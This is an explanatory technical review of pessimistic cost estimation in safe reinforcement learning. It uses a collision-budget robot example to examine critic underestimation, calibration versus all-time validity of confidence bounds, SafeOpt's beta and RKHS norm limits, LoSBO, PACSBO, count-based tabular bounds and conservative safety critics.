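# Pessimistic cost estimates in deep safe reinforcement learning without calibration guarantees

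## Cost estimates, pessimism and calibration in safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. Some of the actions it tries are harmful, which hardly matters in a simulator but matters a good deal on a factory floor. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts harm such as collisions, and requires the agent to keep it below a limit, preferably during learning as well as afterwards.

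To respect the limit, the agent needs to predict an action's cost before taking it. Because predictions can be wrong, many methods deliberately raise the predicted cost, and raise it more where the prediction seems less certain. This pessimistic cost estimate is meant to lie above the true cost, and in some simple problems it provably does. When a neural network supplies both the prediction and the uncertainty, there is usually no such proof, and the estimate can fall below the true cost without anyone noticing.

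### A robot with a budget of 25 collisions

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a according to its policy π, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The environment then moves to a new state, by a law the agent does not know, and returns a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). The agent must find a policy that solves

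maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over everything random in an episode and d is the budget, which a human chooses.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed limiting cost to a budget as the standard formalism when they introduced Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks. A budget states the safety requirement directly. The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision, but the designer has to guess the penalty because there is no way to calculate beforehand which one will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

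The running example is a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal on a floor scattered with pillars. Each step in which it hits something incurs a cost of 1, as in the navigation example that introduces the setting in *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024). An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the cost budget is d = 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 25 as the native limit in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used successor to Safety Gym.

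The limit applies to average cost, so if it is 25 collisions per episode, a robot that has none in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth still meets it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can likewise satisfy the budget in expectation and still take unsafe actions at isolated steps. There are stricter versions, including one that limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst fraction α of outcomes, but most deep methods start from the expected cost.

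Benchmarks usually add up raw costs over an episode, while most learned predictors estimate a discounted sum, in which a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for a discount γ slightly below 1. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a raw limit d over an episode of N steps into a discounted limit of (d/N)·(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the robot's budget of 25 becomes about 2.5. The conversion assumes that collisions are spread evenly over the episode. Twenty-five collisions in the first 25 steps have a discounted sum of about 22, while the same 25 at the very end have one of roughly 0.001. So even with a perfect predictor of discounted cost, a check against the discounted limit can wrongly pass or fail the robot on its raw budget.

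### How a cost critic learns, and how it goes wrong

The cost value of an action is the discounted cost to expect after taking it, if the agent follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], starting from state s and action a.

A cost critic is a neural network that approximates Q. One could train it by driving many full episodes from each state and averaging the totals, but that takes far too much data. The usual shortcut is the Bellman backup, which rests on the fact that the cost from here on equals the cost of this step plus the discounted cost from the next state on:

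Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ·E[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. Suppose the robot clips a pillar, at a cost of 1, and the critic puts the cost from its new position at 3. The training target for the earlier position is then 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, and the training algorithm nudges the network's output towards 3.97 by reducing the squared difference. The 3 in that sum came from the network itself, or more exactly from a delayed copy of it, which keeps the target from shifting at every update. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a safety critic in this way, that is, a cost critic whose cost is the probability of ever reaching a failure state such as a fall.

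Two sources of error follow more or less directly. First, the robot keeps reaching states on which the network was not trained. Safety Gym redraws the layout at the start of every episode so that agents cannot memorise routes, and the policy changes during learning, which takes the robot to new places. The network still outputs a cost estimate for these states, interpolated somehow from the states in its data. Second, a wrong estimate for one state enters the training targets of the states that lead to it, and then the targets of the states before those. Old data can also make the estimates too cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that if the training data include actions from an early, reckless policy, a careful action can look dangerous because of the reckless ones that followed it.

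These errors do not cancel out, because the agent favors actions with low estimated cost. Suppose two actions both truly cost 2, and the critic's error on each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 1 three times out of four and 3 otherwise, so it averages 1.5. Choosing the lower estimate therefore produces an underestimate even though the errors average to zero, and the Bellman backup then propagates it.

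In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) checked whether critics underestimate cost in practice. At points during the training of two established algorithms (constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method with a feedback controller), they compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 fresh episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low in several environments. This shows the direction of the error for those two algorithms, but not that taking the minimum caused it, although that remains the plausible explanation.

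The error can also be large enough to produce impossible values. An implementation note in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a baseline in which the policy minimises the critic's output, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier (an adjustable weight on cost). With costs between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the true cost value must lie between 0 and 100. The critic's estimate fell to about −800, and the run's reward collapsed. The experimenters then prevented the critic from producing negative outputs, which rules out such estimates but does not correct an estimate of 0 when the true value is 30.

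### Why the same error is worse in a cost than in a reward

Reward critics make the same kind of error (with the sign reversed, since agents seek high reward), and researchers have tolerated it for decades. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, explain why cost is different. Reward estimates only have to rank the actions correctly, so subtracting 2 from every estimate doesn't change which action the agent chooses. But the agent compares cost estimates with a fixed limit. Subtracting 2 from every cost estimate gives an action with a true discounted cost of 4 an estimate of 2, which is under the limit of 2.5, even though the ranking of the actions is unchanged.

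Reward errors that change the ordering also do harm, by reducing performance. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) treat the difference between reward and cost as the crux of safe exploration. They tolerate poor reward while the agent learns but require the cost constraint to hold in every episode. Ray and colleagues apply the same priority in their benchmark rules, ranking any agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that keeps it.

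Errors in reward and cost estimates also differ in how they get corrected. An agent that overestimates an action's reward learns of the error by trying the action, and loses a little time. If it underestimates the cost, it also learns by trying the action, but has a collision in the process.

### Adding a margin for uncertainty

The standard remedy is to act on a raised estimate:

pessimistic cost = predicted cost + k × uncertainty

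The pessimism coefficient k sets how many standard deviations are added to the predicted cost. Guo and colleagues train several cost critics separately and use their mean as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. They say they modelled the formula on the upper confidence bound used in bandit problems, which are one-step decision problems where such a bound has a proof. Suppose the robot's critics have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 for some route. With k = 1 the pessimistic cost is 2.4, which is within the limit of 2.5, but with k = 2 it is 2.8, which exceeds the limit. How reliable the pessimistic cost is depends on whether 0.4 is a fair measure of how wrong the prediction of 2.0 might be.

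The word "uncertainty" can mean two things, so we need to specify which one the 0.4 should measure. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) explains the difference with a biased coin. Someone who has seen only three flips is unsure of the coin's probability of heads. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with more flips. After a million flips, they know the probability almost exactly, but the next flip is still random. This randomness is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data do not reduce. For the robot, an obstacle that moves erratically creates aleatoric uncertainty, while a kind of corridor missing from the training data creates epistemic uncertainty.

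Since the budget limits expected cost, the luck of single episodes has already been averaged into the quantity the critic is predicting. What can put the estimate on the wrong side of the truth is ignorance, so the margin should be epistemic. A margin made of aleatoric uncertainty would keep the robot away from the erratic obstacle however well the critic knew its average cost, and might add nothing at all in the unfamiliar corridor. (With a CVaR limit the matter changes, because there the spread of outcomes is part of what the limit restricts.)

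Epistemic uncertainty is hard to estimate for a critic that learns from its own predictions, because the network can fit its targets closely and still be wrong if the targets are wrong. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) notes that the estimate must account for the uncertainty of the training targets as well as for whether the network was trained on the state at all.

### Calibrated on average, valid everywhere, or merely high

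Coverage is the share of cases in which the true cost lies at or below the stated upper bound. A bound is calibrated if its coverage matches its stated confidence, so a 90% bound holds in 90% of cases. Both definitions are ambiguous until "case" is defined.

Calibration in the ordinary statistical sense is measured over draws from a data set. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it for models that predict the next state: events to which the model gives probability 0.8 should happen about 80% of the time, over independent samples from one fixed distribution. They add that a calibrated model can still be useless, for example if it gives every transition the same average probability. A worse problem for safety is that a bound can be calibrated on average and still fail everywhere a collision could happen. Suppose 90% of a robot's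 recorded states are open floor, where its 90% cost bound always holds, and 10% are next to pillars, where it always fails. The agent makes the problem worse because it prefers actions with low bounds, including those whose bounds are too low.

The safety proofs require something much stronger. As and colleagues define an "all-time well-calibrated" model of how the environment moves from state to state. With f for the true dynamics, μₙ for the model's prediction after episode n and σₙ for its stated uncertainty, the definition requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

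|f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)| ≤ βₙ·σₙ(s, a) for all states s, all actions a and all episodes n at once

and likewise for each component of the state. Here βₙ plays the part of k. The order of the phrases is the important thing. With δ = 0.05, the condition says that 95 of 100 entire training runs contain no failure of the bound anywhere. It does not say that 95 of 100 predictions are good. The gap between the two is enormous: a bound that holds at 99% of steps, with independent failures, fails about ten times in one episode of 1,000 steps, and the chance of an episode without any failure is about 1 in 23,000.

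The argument for safety is short, but it requires the strong condition. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that if the set of next states the model allows always includes the true one, and every state in the set is safe, then the true next state is safe. Wendl and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cumulative cost. They take the highest expected cost under any model within the stated error, which must be at least the expected cost under the true dynamics because the condition places the true dynamics among those models.

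For Gaussian processes, a class of statistical models with exact formulas for their uncertainty, As and colleagues derive the calibration condition from assumptions about how complex the true dynamics can be. For neural networks, papers tend to point to recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's stated probabilities using held-out data. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) is typical. It calls the assumption crucial, says that without it the model's epistemic uncertainty does not provably guide exploration, and notes that one-step predictions of neural networks can be recalibrated. But recalibration, as Malik and colleagues describe it, aims at calibration on average over a data distribution, in the limit of enough data, while the proofs assume validity everywhere and at all times. The literature uses "calibrated" for both,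 so the difference is easy to miss.

Some researchers make neither claim for their critics and only train them to give high estimates. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a safety critic to overestimate the probability of failure, and Guo and colleagues add a term to their critic's training objective that raises cost estimates by an amount that depends on a hand-set weight. This counteracts the drift towards underestimation and may well prevent collisions. But a critic whose estimates are too high by 1 on average still underestimates the cost wherever its own downward error exceeds the added amount, and the training objective doesn't identify those places. Raising the estimates further helps until they exceed the budget for every action, at which point the bound holds but the robot doesn't move.

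Most deep safe reinforcement learning methods lack the argument that made the original estimate an upper bound on the true cost. Some keep the formula, a prediction plus a coefficient times an uncertainty, while others keep only the aim of estimating cost pessimistically. Where the formula remains, the coefficient is tuned and the uncertainty is whatever the networks provide. Whether the true cost stays below the estimate, and what happens to the robot when it doesn't, are therefore empirical questions.

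## The confidence bound in safe bandits and the assumptions it needs

In a bandit problem, no decision has consequences for later ones. Suppose engineers want to tune a single number in the robot's controller, such as how sharply it steers around pillars. In each round they pick a setting x, let the robot drive, and record a cost. Some settings will wreck the robot, and the engineers don't know beforehand exactly which ones.

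SafeOpt (Sui et al., 2015) is a popular algorithm for this problem, and it has been proven, with high probability, never to try an unsafe setting. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn et al., 2024) describes it for a performance score that must stay above a threshold. Reversing the signs turns the score into a cost g(x) that must stay at or below a limit d, and turns the algorithm's lower bound on performance into an upper bound on cost. The aim is then to find the setting with the lowest cost without trying any above the limit.

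### How SafeOpt chooses what to try

The engineers first supply at least one setting they already know is safe. Without it, the algorithm could not take any measurements.

After each round, a Gaussian process uses the measurements so far to compute two numbers for every possible setting: a mean μ(x), which is the best guess of the cost, and a standard deviation σ(x), which is the uncertainty in that guess. Both depend on a kernel k(x, x′), a function chosen in advance that fixes how similar the costs at two settings should be. The common squared exponential kernel equals 1 when the settings coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by its length scale. So σ is small near settings the robot has tried and large far away from them. With the kernel fixed, σ depends on where the measurements were taken but not on the costs measured there, so surprising results shift the mean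 without increasing the uncertainty.

The upper bound on the cost is then

u(x) = μ(x) + β·σ(x)

and the lower bound is the same with a minus sign. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so u(x) never rises from one round to the next.

To decide which new settings are safe, the algorithm uses another piece of prior knowledge, a Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how much the cost can change per unit of x. A setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

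u(x) + L·|x − x′| ≤ d

If the limit is 2.5, the upper bound at x = 0.40 is 1.9, and L is 4, then every setting within 0.15 of 0.40 counts as safe.

Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers the settings that could still have the lowest cost and those where a low measurement could enlarge the set. It picks the one with the widest gap between its lower and upper bounds. The robot drives with that setting, SafeOpt updates the Gaussian process with the result, and the next round begins.

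The rule for choosing inside the safe set can't cause harm as long as everything in the set really is safe. That holds if L is correct and the true cost never exceeds u, so safety depends mostly on β.

### The formula for β

SafeOpt needs the following to hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

|g(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜ·σₜ(x) for all settings x and all rounds t at once

This is the same kind of demand as the all-time calibration condition in the previous section, but here there is a theorem behind it. According to Fiedler and colleagues, analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms mostly use a result of Chowdhury and Gopalan from 2017, which gives

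βₜ = B + R·√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R limits the size of the measurement noise. The maximum information gain γₜ₋₁ is the most that t − 1 measurements could reveal about the function, and it grows with t. A smaller permitted failure probability δ also makes β larger. B is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of the true cost function.

A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is roughly the set of functions that one can build, or approximate, by adding up bumps shaped like the kernel. Each bump has a centre xᵢ and a weight αᵢ, and the squared norm of the function is the sum of αᵢ·αⱼ·k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs (i, j). With the squared exponential kernel, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3. Adding a second bump of height 3 far from the first raises the norm to √(9 + 9), or about 4.2, even though the curve is no higher than before. Functions with many bumps, or with steep changes over short distances,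 have large norms.

With B = 10, R = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and an information gain of 5, the square root is about 4.6, so β = 10 + 0.46, or roughly 10.5. If the information gain were 50, β would still be only about 11. The noise and the confidence level hardly matter in this example. The formula adds B in full, so β exceeds 10 whatever the data.

Fiedler and colleagues list published implementations that fix β at 2, 3 or 4, and they know of no earlier implementation that used a theoretically valid value. Part of the reason is that valid values are often so large that the algorithm does not explore. For a steering setting with a mean cost of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, β = 2 gives an upper bound of 2.2, which is under the limit of 2.5. With β = 10.5 the bound is 3.05, which is over the limit, so the robot is not allowed to try the setting.

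The formula's β has to be large enough for the worst function of norm 10, and a much smaller β might be enough for most of the others, so that doesn't yet show that β = 2 is dangerous.

### What happens with β = 2 or a wrong norm limit

Fiedler and colleagues tested this on 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, which they generated using a squared exponential kernel to have a known norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether the whole function lay inside the band given by β = 2.

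On average, a function left the confidence band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, larger than the average, so the failures must be spread very unevenly, with some functions leaving the band most of the time and many rarely or never. The failure rate would probably be lower in use because, as the paper describes it, the measurements all came from between 0 and 1 while the check covered the full interval, three quarters of which held no data.

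A function that leaves the band does harm only if the algorithm acts on the error, so the more informative experiment ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. The safety threshold was slightly on the unsafe side of each function's average value. The table gives the results for β = 2 and for the theoretically valid formula with three norm limits, of which 10 is the true one. Final performance is the value at the setting the algorithm estimates to be best, as a share of the distance from the safety threshold to the true optimum.

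| Version of SafeOpt | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm limit 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm limit 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm limit 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With β = 2, about one run in 25 tried an unsafe setting. On the worst of the hundred generated functions, 28.62% of runs did. The paper's text gives this figure as the result for one function, and only the table shows that the function was the worst.

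In the row for a norm limit of 2.5, the average violation rate of 0.86% is below the permitted failure probability of 1%. But SafeOpt's guarantee is at most 1% for each function, and an engineer has only one function. If it happened to be the worst of these hundred, the robot would break the safety limit in 13% of runs. A bound can therefore be calibrated on average without being valid for every function, even in a problem with a single input and the correct kernel.

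The correct norm limit eliminated violations, but nearly a third of the runs made no progress. Doubling the limit as a precaution raised that share to more than two thirds.

### Why nobody can supply the norm limit

The method works if someone knows B. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical characterisations of the RKHS norm and concluded that none of them gives a way to calculate it from realistic prior knowledge. Some express the norm through the function's values on a finite set of points, but these need exact values and generally yield only lower limits. For certain kernels the norm is a kind of energy that is larger when the function oscillates rapidly. This helps with intuition, but an engineer who knows that the robot's cost varies "fairly smoothly" with steering still can't say whether the norm is 3 or 30. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications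 for control*, a later summary for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) say that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot at present be made reliably safe in practice while their safety depends on B.

Trial and error isn't a suitable way to find a good value of β, because the trials must also be safe, and adjusting β until the crashes stop means allowing crashes during tuning. Choosing a very high limit doesn't work well either, as the table shows, and without knowing the scale, nobody can tell what counts as very high.

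The norm also depends on the whole function, including the part the robot must never visit, where the function is likely to be roughest. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. The state shrinks toward zero when a = 0.9999 but grows exponentially when a = 1.0001. At the edge of stability, a tiny change in a therefore produces an enormous change in the outcome, which is hard to predict from measurements on the safe side.

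Most other uses of kernels don't have this problem. Their theory requires the norm to be finite, but the algorithm never needs its value. SafeOpt has to put the number into its formula before the first trial. (It also requires the right kernel, including the length scale, and a later section covers functions that violate these assumptions.)

### Replacing the norm with a slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose to leave the Gaussian process out of the safety decision altogether. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), assumes a known Lipschitz constant L, as SafeOpt already does, and a known limit E on the size of the noise. If a trial at x gave a measured cost y, the algorithm adds x′ to the safe set when

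y + E + L·|x − x′| ≤ d

The proof is that the true cost at x is at most y + E, and moving to x′ adds at most L times the distance. With a measured cost of 1.6, noise of at most 0.1, L = 4 and a limit of 2.5, every setting within 0.2 of x is safe. This is certain if L and E are right. The Gaussian process still guides the search for the best setting, but β is now an ordinary tuning parameter that can no longer cause a crash.

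On the same test functions, LoSBO had no violations, nearly all runs started, and final performance was 90.90%, better than every version of SafeOpt. The comparison somewhat favors LoSBO because the experimenters computed L from the true function and added 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee that it will eventually explore everything it safely can.

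Tokmak and colleagues object that the noise limit and the Lipschitz constant are usually unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. That seems right when only data is available. The reply in the summary for control engineers is that a slope limit at least has a physical meaning, so it can come from knowledge of the machine or from a detailed simulation, though practitioners must judge case by case whether to trust it. It is easier for an engineer to assess whether a slope of 4 is plausible than whether a norm of 10 is.

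### Estimating the norm from data

The other response is to estimate B while the algorithm runs. The obvious estimate is the norm of the Gaussian process mean, which can be computed exactly, but it approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate, so it makes B too small, which is dangerous.

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) therefore generates thousands of random functions that fit the measurements up to noise and have random bumps elsewhere. It computes the norm of each function and takes the average plus a statistical margin. In three examples with a true norm of 1, this rule required a norm limit of 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The estimate is cautious at first and tightens with more data, as it should.

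The estimate is an upper limit on the true norm only under a new assumption, that the true norm doesn't exceed the expected norm of the random functions. The paper says this can fail when the true norm is very large, there are few measurements, and the random bumps are too small. It leaves a safety proof for the full algorithm to later work.

Tokmak and colleagues supplied that proof in 2025 for an improved method. It generates 1,000 random functions, sorts them by norm, and discards some of the largest, with a statistical rule limiting how many. The new assumption is that the true function's norm behaves like one more independent draw from the distribution that produced the random norms. With the paper's settings, the theorem guarantees safety in all rounds with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this guarantee holds with 99% confidence. It is much weaker than the 99% at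 which Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt.

In a test on 200 generated functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate fell below the true norm for two of them, within the permitted 10%. However, those functions were also sums of kernel bumps with random centres, much like the ones the method generates, so the assumption was likely to be close to true. Tests on physical systems are scarcer. The algorithm tuned two parameters of a controller that balances a real pendulum, and all 30 trials were safe. This is encouraging, but 30 trials are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%.

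The paper acknowledges that generating random functions amounts to placing a prior on the true cost function, since a real machine's cost function is fixed and nobody has access to a distribution it was drawn from. The original theorem covers every function with norm up to B, whereas the new one covers functions that resemble the output of a particular random generator. The new approach is easier to run, but its assumption may be no easier to check.

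### Counting visits in small sequential problems

In sequential problems, where actions also change the state, safety can be proved without any norm or slope if the problem is tabular, meaning it has few enough states and actions to keep a separate record for each state-action pair.

Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, start with the case in which the agent knows how actions change the state but doesn't know the costs. Their algorithm, C-UCRL, records how often the agent has tried action a in state s, written N(s, a), and the average cost ĉ(s, a) it observed there. For costs between 0 and 1, the upper bound is

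ĉ(s, a) + √(ℓ / (2·N(s, a))), or 1 if that is smaller

Here ℓ is a logarithmic term that grows with the number of states, actions and steps, and with the required confidence. The bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to be from the true mean. The bound treats each state–action pair separately and assumes nothing about how costs in different states are related.

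C-UCRL then looks for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost meets the limit. A policy's pessimistic cost is the average of the upper bounds on cost for each state-action pair, weighted by how often the policy would visit that pair. C-UCRL can calculate these frequencies exactly because it knows the transitions. If all the upper bounds hold, the policy's true average cost can't exceed its pessimistic cost. Zheng and Ratliff prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy C-UCRL executes meets the limit.

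They illustrate this with a choice between two actions, where the more rewarding one is too costly to take every time. The best policy takes it with probability 0.75, and in their simulation the average share of times it was taken stayed at or below 0.75 throughout learning. Costs of 0.6 and 0.2 with a limit of 0.5 would give the same optimum. If the agent underestimated the larger cost as 0.5, it would take the rewarding action every time and incur an average cost of 0.6, above the limit. If the agent overestimated that cost as 0.8, it would take the action only half the time, which would keep the average cost at 0.4 but give up some reward. Pessimistic estimates err on the high side by design, and the error shrinks as N grows.

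When the transitions are also unknown, as they usually are, an upper bound on the cost of each step is not enough. Suppose hitting a pillar costs 1 and the robot's model has this cost exactly right. If the model estimates from data that the chance of skidding into the pillar is 2%, but the real chance is 4%, its cost prediction is half what it should be.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, handle this by counting transitions too. They estimate the probability of each transition as the share of visits to (s, a) that led to s′, and use the counts to set an interval around the estimate. Together the intervals define a set of plausible transition laws that, with high probability, contains the true one in every episode. The pessimistic cost of a step is the average observed cost plus two margins, one for the uncertainty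 of that average and one for the error in the estimated transitions. The second margin is large enough that the predicted cost of an episode, under any plausible transition law, is at least the true expected cost. Choosing policies whose predicted cost is within budget therefore keeps the true expected cost within budget in every episode of learning, with high probability.

The agent also needs a baseline policy whose expected cost it knows to be strictly below the budget. Like SafeOpt's starting set, this policy gives the agent a safe choice in the first episodes, when the counts are too low for it to approve anything else. C-UCRL also starts from a baseline policy and continues to run it for part of each episode so that the counts keep growing everywhere.

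The proofs are sound, but the margins can be very large. One term in the margin of Yu and colleagues is at least 10,000·H²·S² divided by the number of visits, for episodes of H steps and S states. With H = S = 10, a state-action pair needs over a hundred million visits before that term falls below 1, the highest possible cost of a step. Constants matter little for how quickly reward losses grow with the number of episodes, which is the main subject of this kind of work, but they matter a lot for a robot that must follow its baseline policy until the margins are small enough.

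### When no state comes up twice

Even C-UCRL's simpler margin requires many visits to each state-action pair. For 10 states, 4 actions, one cost limit, δ = 0.05 and ten million steps, ℓ is about 57. The margin is 5.3 after one visit, although the cost itself can't exceed 1. It takes 29 visits for the margin to fall below 1, so that the bound can rule out some possible costs. The robot's budget of 25 collisions in 1,000 steps allows an average cost of 0.025 per step. Each state-action pair needs more than 45,000 visits to bring the margin down to 0.025, even if the robot never hits anything during those visits.

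The robot from the running example will not visit any state 45,000 times, because its state consists of distances and speeds measured to several decimal places, and it will probably never see exactly the same combination again. In its current state, N is 0 for every action, so the upper bound is 1 everywhere, both on open floor and at the edge of a pillar. That bound is valid, since no step can cost more than 1, but it contains no information from the data. Every policy has a pessimistic average cost of 1, forty times the limit, so the agent can't approve any of them. More driving doesn't help, because it only adds counts of 1 to states that won't recur.

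Rounding the measurements can make states repeat, but ten readings with ten levels each still give ten billion combinations. Coarser rounding puts a robot that is about to touch a pillar in the same cell as one that still has room to turn. Pooling their counts makes sense only if the cost is nearly the same throughout the cell. This is a smoothness assumption, and the proof then requires a numerical bound on how much the cost varies within a cell.

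Any method that generalises from states the robot has seen to states it hasn't needs an assumption of this kind. For a Gaussian process, the assumption consists of the kernel and the norm limit, whether the process models the cost directly or, as in some methods discussed later, the environment's dynamics. For LoSBO, it is the limit on the slope. A neural cost critic also generalises, and does so in problems far too large for the other methods, but its training provides neither a norm limit nor a slope limit for the true cost, so β can't be calculated.

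## Critics trained to overestimate the probability of failure

Since nobody can calculate β for a neural critic, some methods leave out the uncertainty estimate and train the critic itself to give high values. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains a safety critic this way. In the running example, suppose a collision now ends the episode, so the robot can fail at most once per episode. The budget becomes a limit χ on the probability of failure per episode, and χ = 0.03 allows the robot to crash in 3 episodes out of 100.

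### A safety critic with no added pessimism

At about the same time, Srinivasan and colleagues developed SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a simpler method that does not push the critic's estimates upward. The critic learns by Bellman backup, with a training target of 1 in a failure state and γ times the estimate for the next state and action elsewhere. With γ = 0.99, a crash that is certain to happen in 100 steps gets a value of only 0.37, so even a critic that learns its targets perfectly understates the probability of distant failures.

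The agent uses the critic as a mask, rejecting every action whose estimated probability of failure exceeds a threshold and choosing among the rest according to its policy. This only works if the critic is reasonable from the start, so training has two phases. In the first, the agent explores widely enough to fail many times in a setting where failures are tolerable, for example because the robot is simulated or moves slowly. In the second, it learns a new task with the mask in place.

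Old data from a reckless policy would make the critic too cautious, so Srinivasan and colleagues train it on fresh episodes in which the mask was already active. The critic therefore predicts the failures of a policy that it also restricts. If it wrongly clears a dangerous action, the mistake is corrected only after the robot has tried that action, which does little harm in the first phase and a lot in the second. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and in-hand manipulation, SQRL had substantially fewer safety incidents on the new task than standard methods, but the safety of the masked policy still depends on how accurate the critic's estimates are.

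### Raising the estimates for the policy's actions

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* adds a term to the critic's training loss. The term comes from conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020 for learning from a fixed data set. There the danger is overestimated reward, so the original term lowers estimates. With the sign reversed, it raises estimates of failure. The critic minimises

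α·(average Q on recorded actions − average Q on the policy's actions) + ½·average of (Q − target)²

Both averages in the first part use states from the replay buffer, which stores past steps. The recorded actions are those the robot took in those states, and the policy's actions are those its current policy would choose there. Minimising the loss pushes estimates down for the recorded actions and up for the policy's actions, while the squared part pulls all of them towards the usual Bellman target. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts.

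For an idealised critic that can set every estimate independently, the effect on a single action is easy to work out. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target + α·(π(a|s) / π_D(a|s) − 1)

where π_D(a|s) is the share of the recorded actions in state s that were a. If the policy now chooses an action twice as often as it appears in the data, its estimate rises by α. If the policy chooses it half as often, the estimate falls by α/2. The result looks like a prediction plus a margin, but the margin does not measure uncertainty. It depends on how the policy differs from the data, and it is the same whether the buffer holds ten visits to the state or ten million.

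Suppose the robot can pass a pillar on the left, with a true failure probability of 0.2, or on the right, with 0.4. The buffer contains both equally often, but the policy has learned to go left 75% of the time. With α = 0.5 and correct targets, the critic estimates 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 for left and 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 for right. Averaged over the policy's choices, its estimate is 0.375 against a true value of 0.25, so it is conservative on average. But it gives the more dangerous side a third of the other side's failure probability. A real network can't set its estimates independently, so the shifts won't match these values exactly, but the loss pushes in the same directions.

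The experiments used α = 0.5. Performance was nearly the same at 0.05 and 5, even though the shift in the formula above changes by a factor of 100 over that range. Perhaps the policy stayed so close to the recorded data that the shift was small in every case, or other parts of the algorithm mattered more. Either way, the results are hard to attribute to any particular amount of overestimation.

### The check before each action

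The critic influences the policy updates through a Lagrange multiplier, and it also screens actions while the robot drives. An action passes if its estimate is at most

ε = (1 − γ)·(χ − V̂)

where V̂ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V̂ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. It can't exceed 0.0003 even after a round without failures. After a round in which more than 3% of episodes failed, it is negative, and no estimate that is a valid probability can pass.

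In the pseudocode, the robot draws an action from its policy, checks the action's estimated probability of failure against a threshold, and draws again if the action doesn't pass. Since this might never end, the implementation stops after 100 draws and takes the action with the lowest estimate. The main text describes a slightly different rule, in which the robot always makes 100 draws and takes the action with the lowest estimate, so the threshold doesn't affect the choice. The two rules probably behave similarly because the thresholds are so small.

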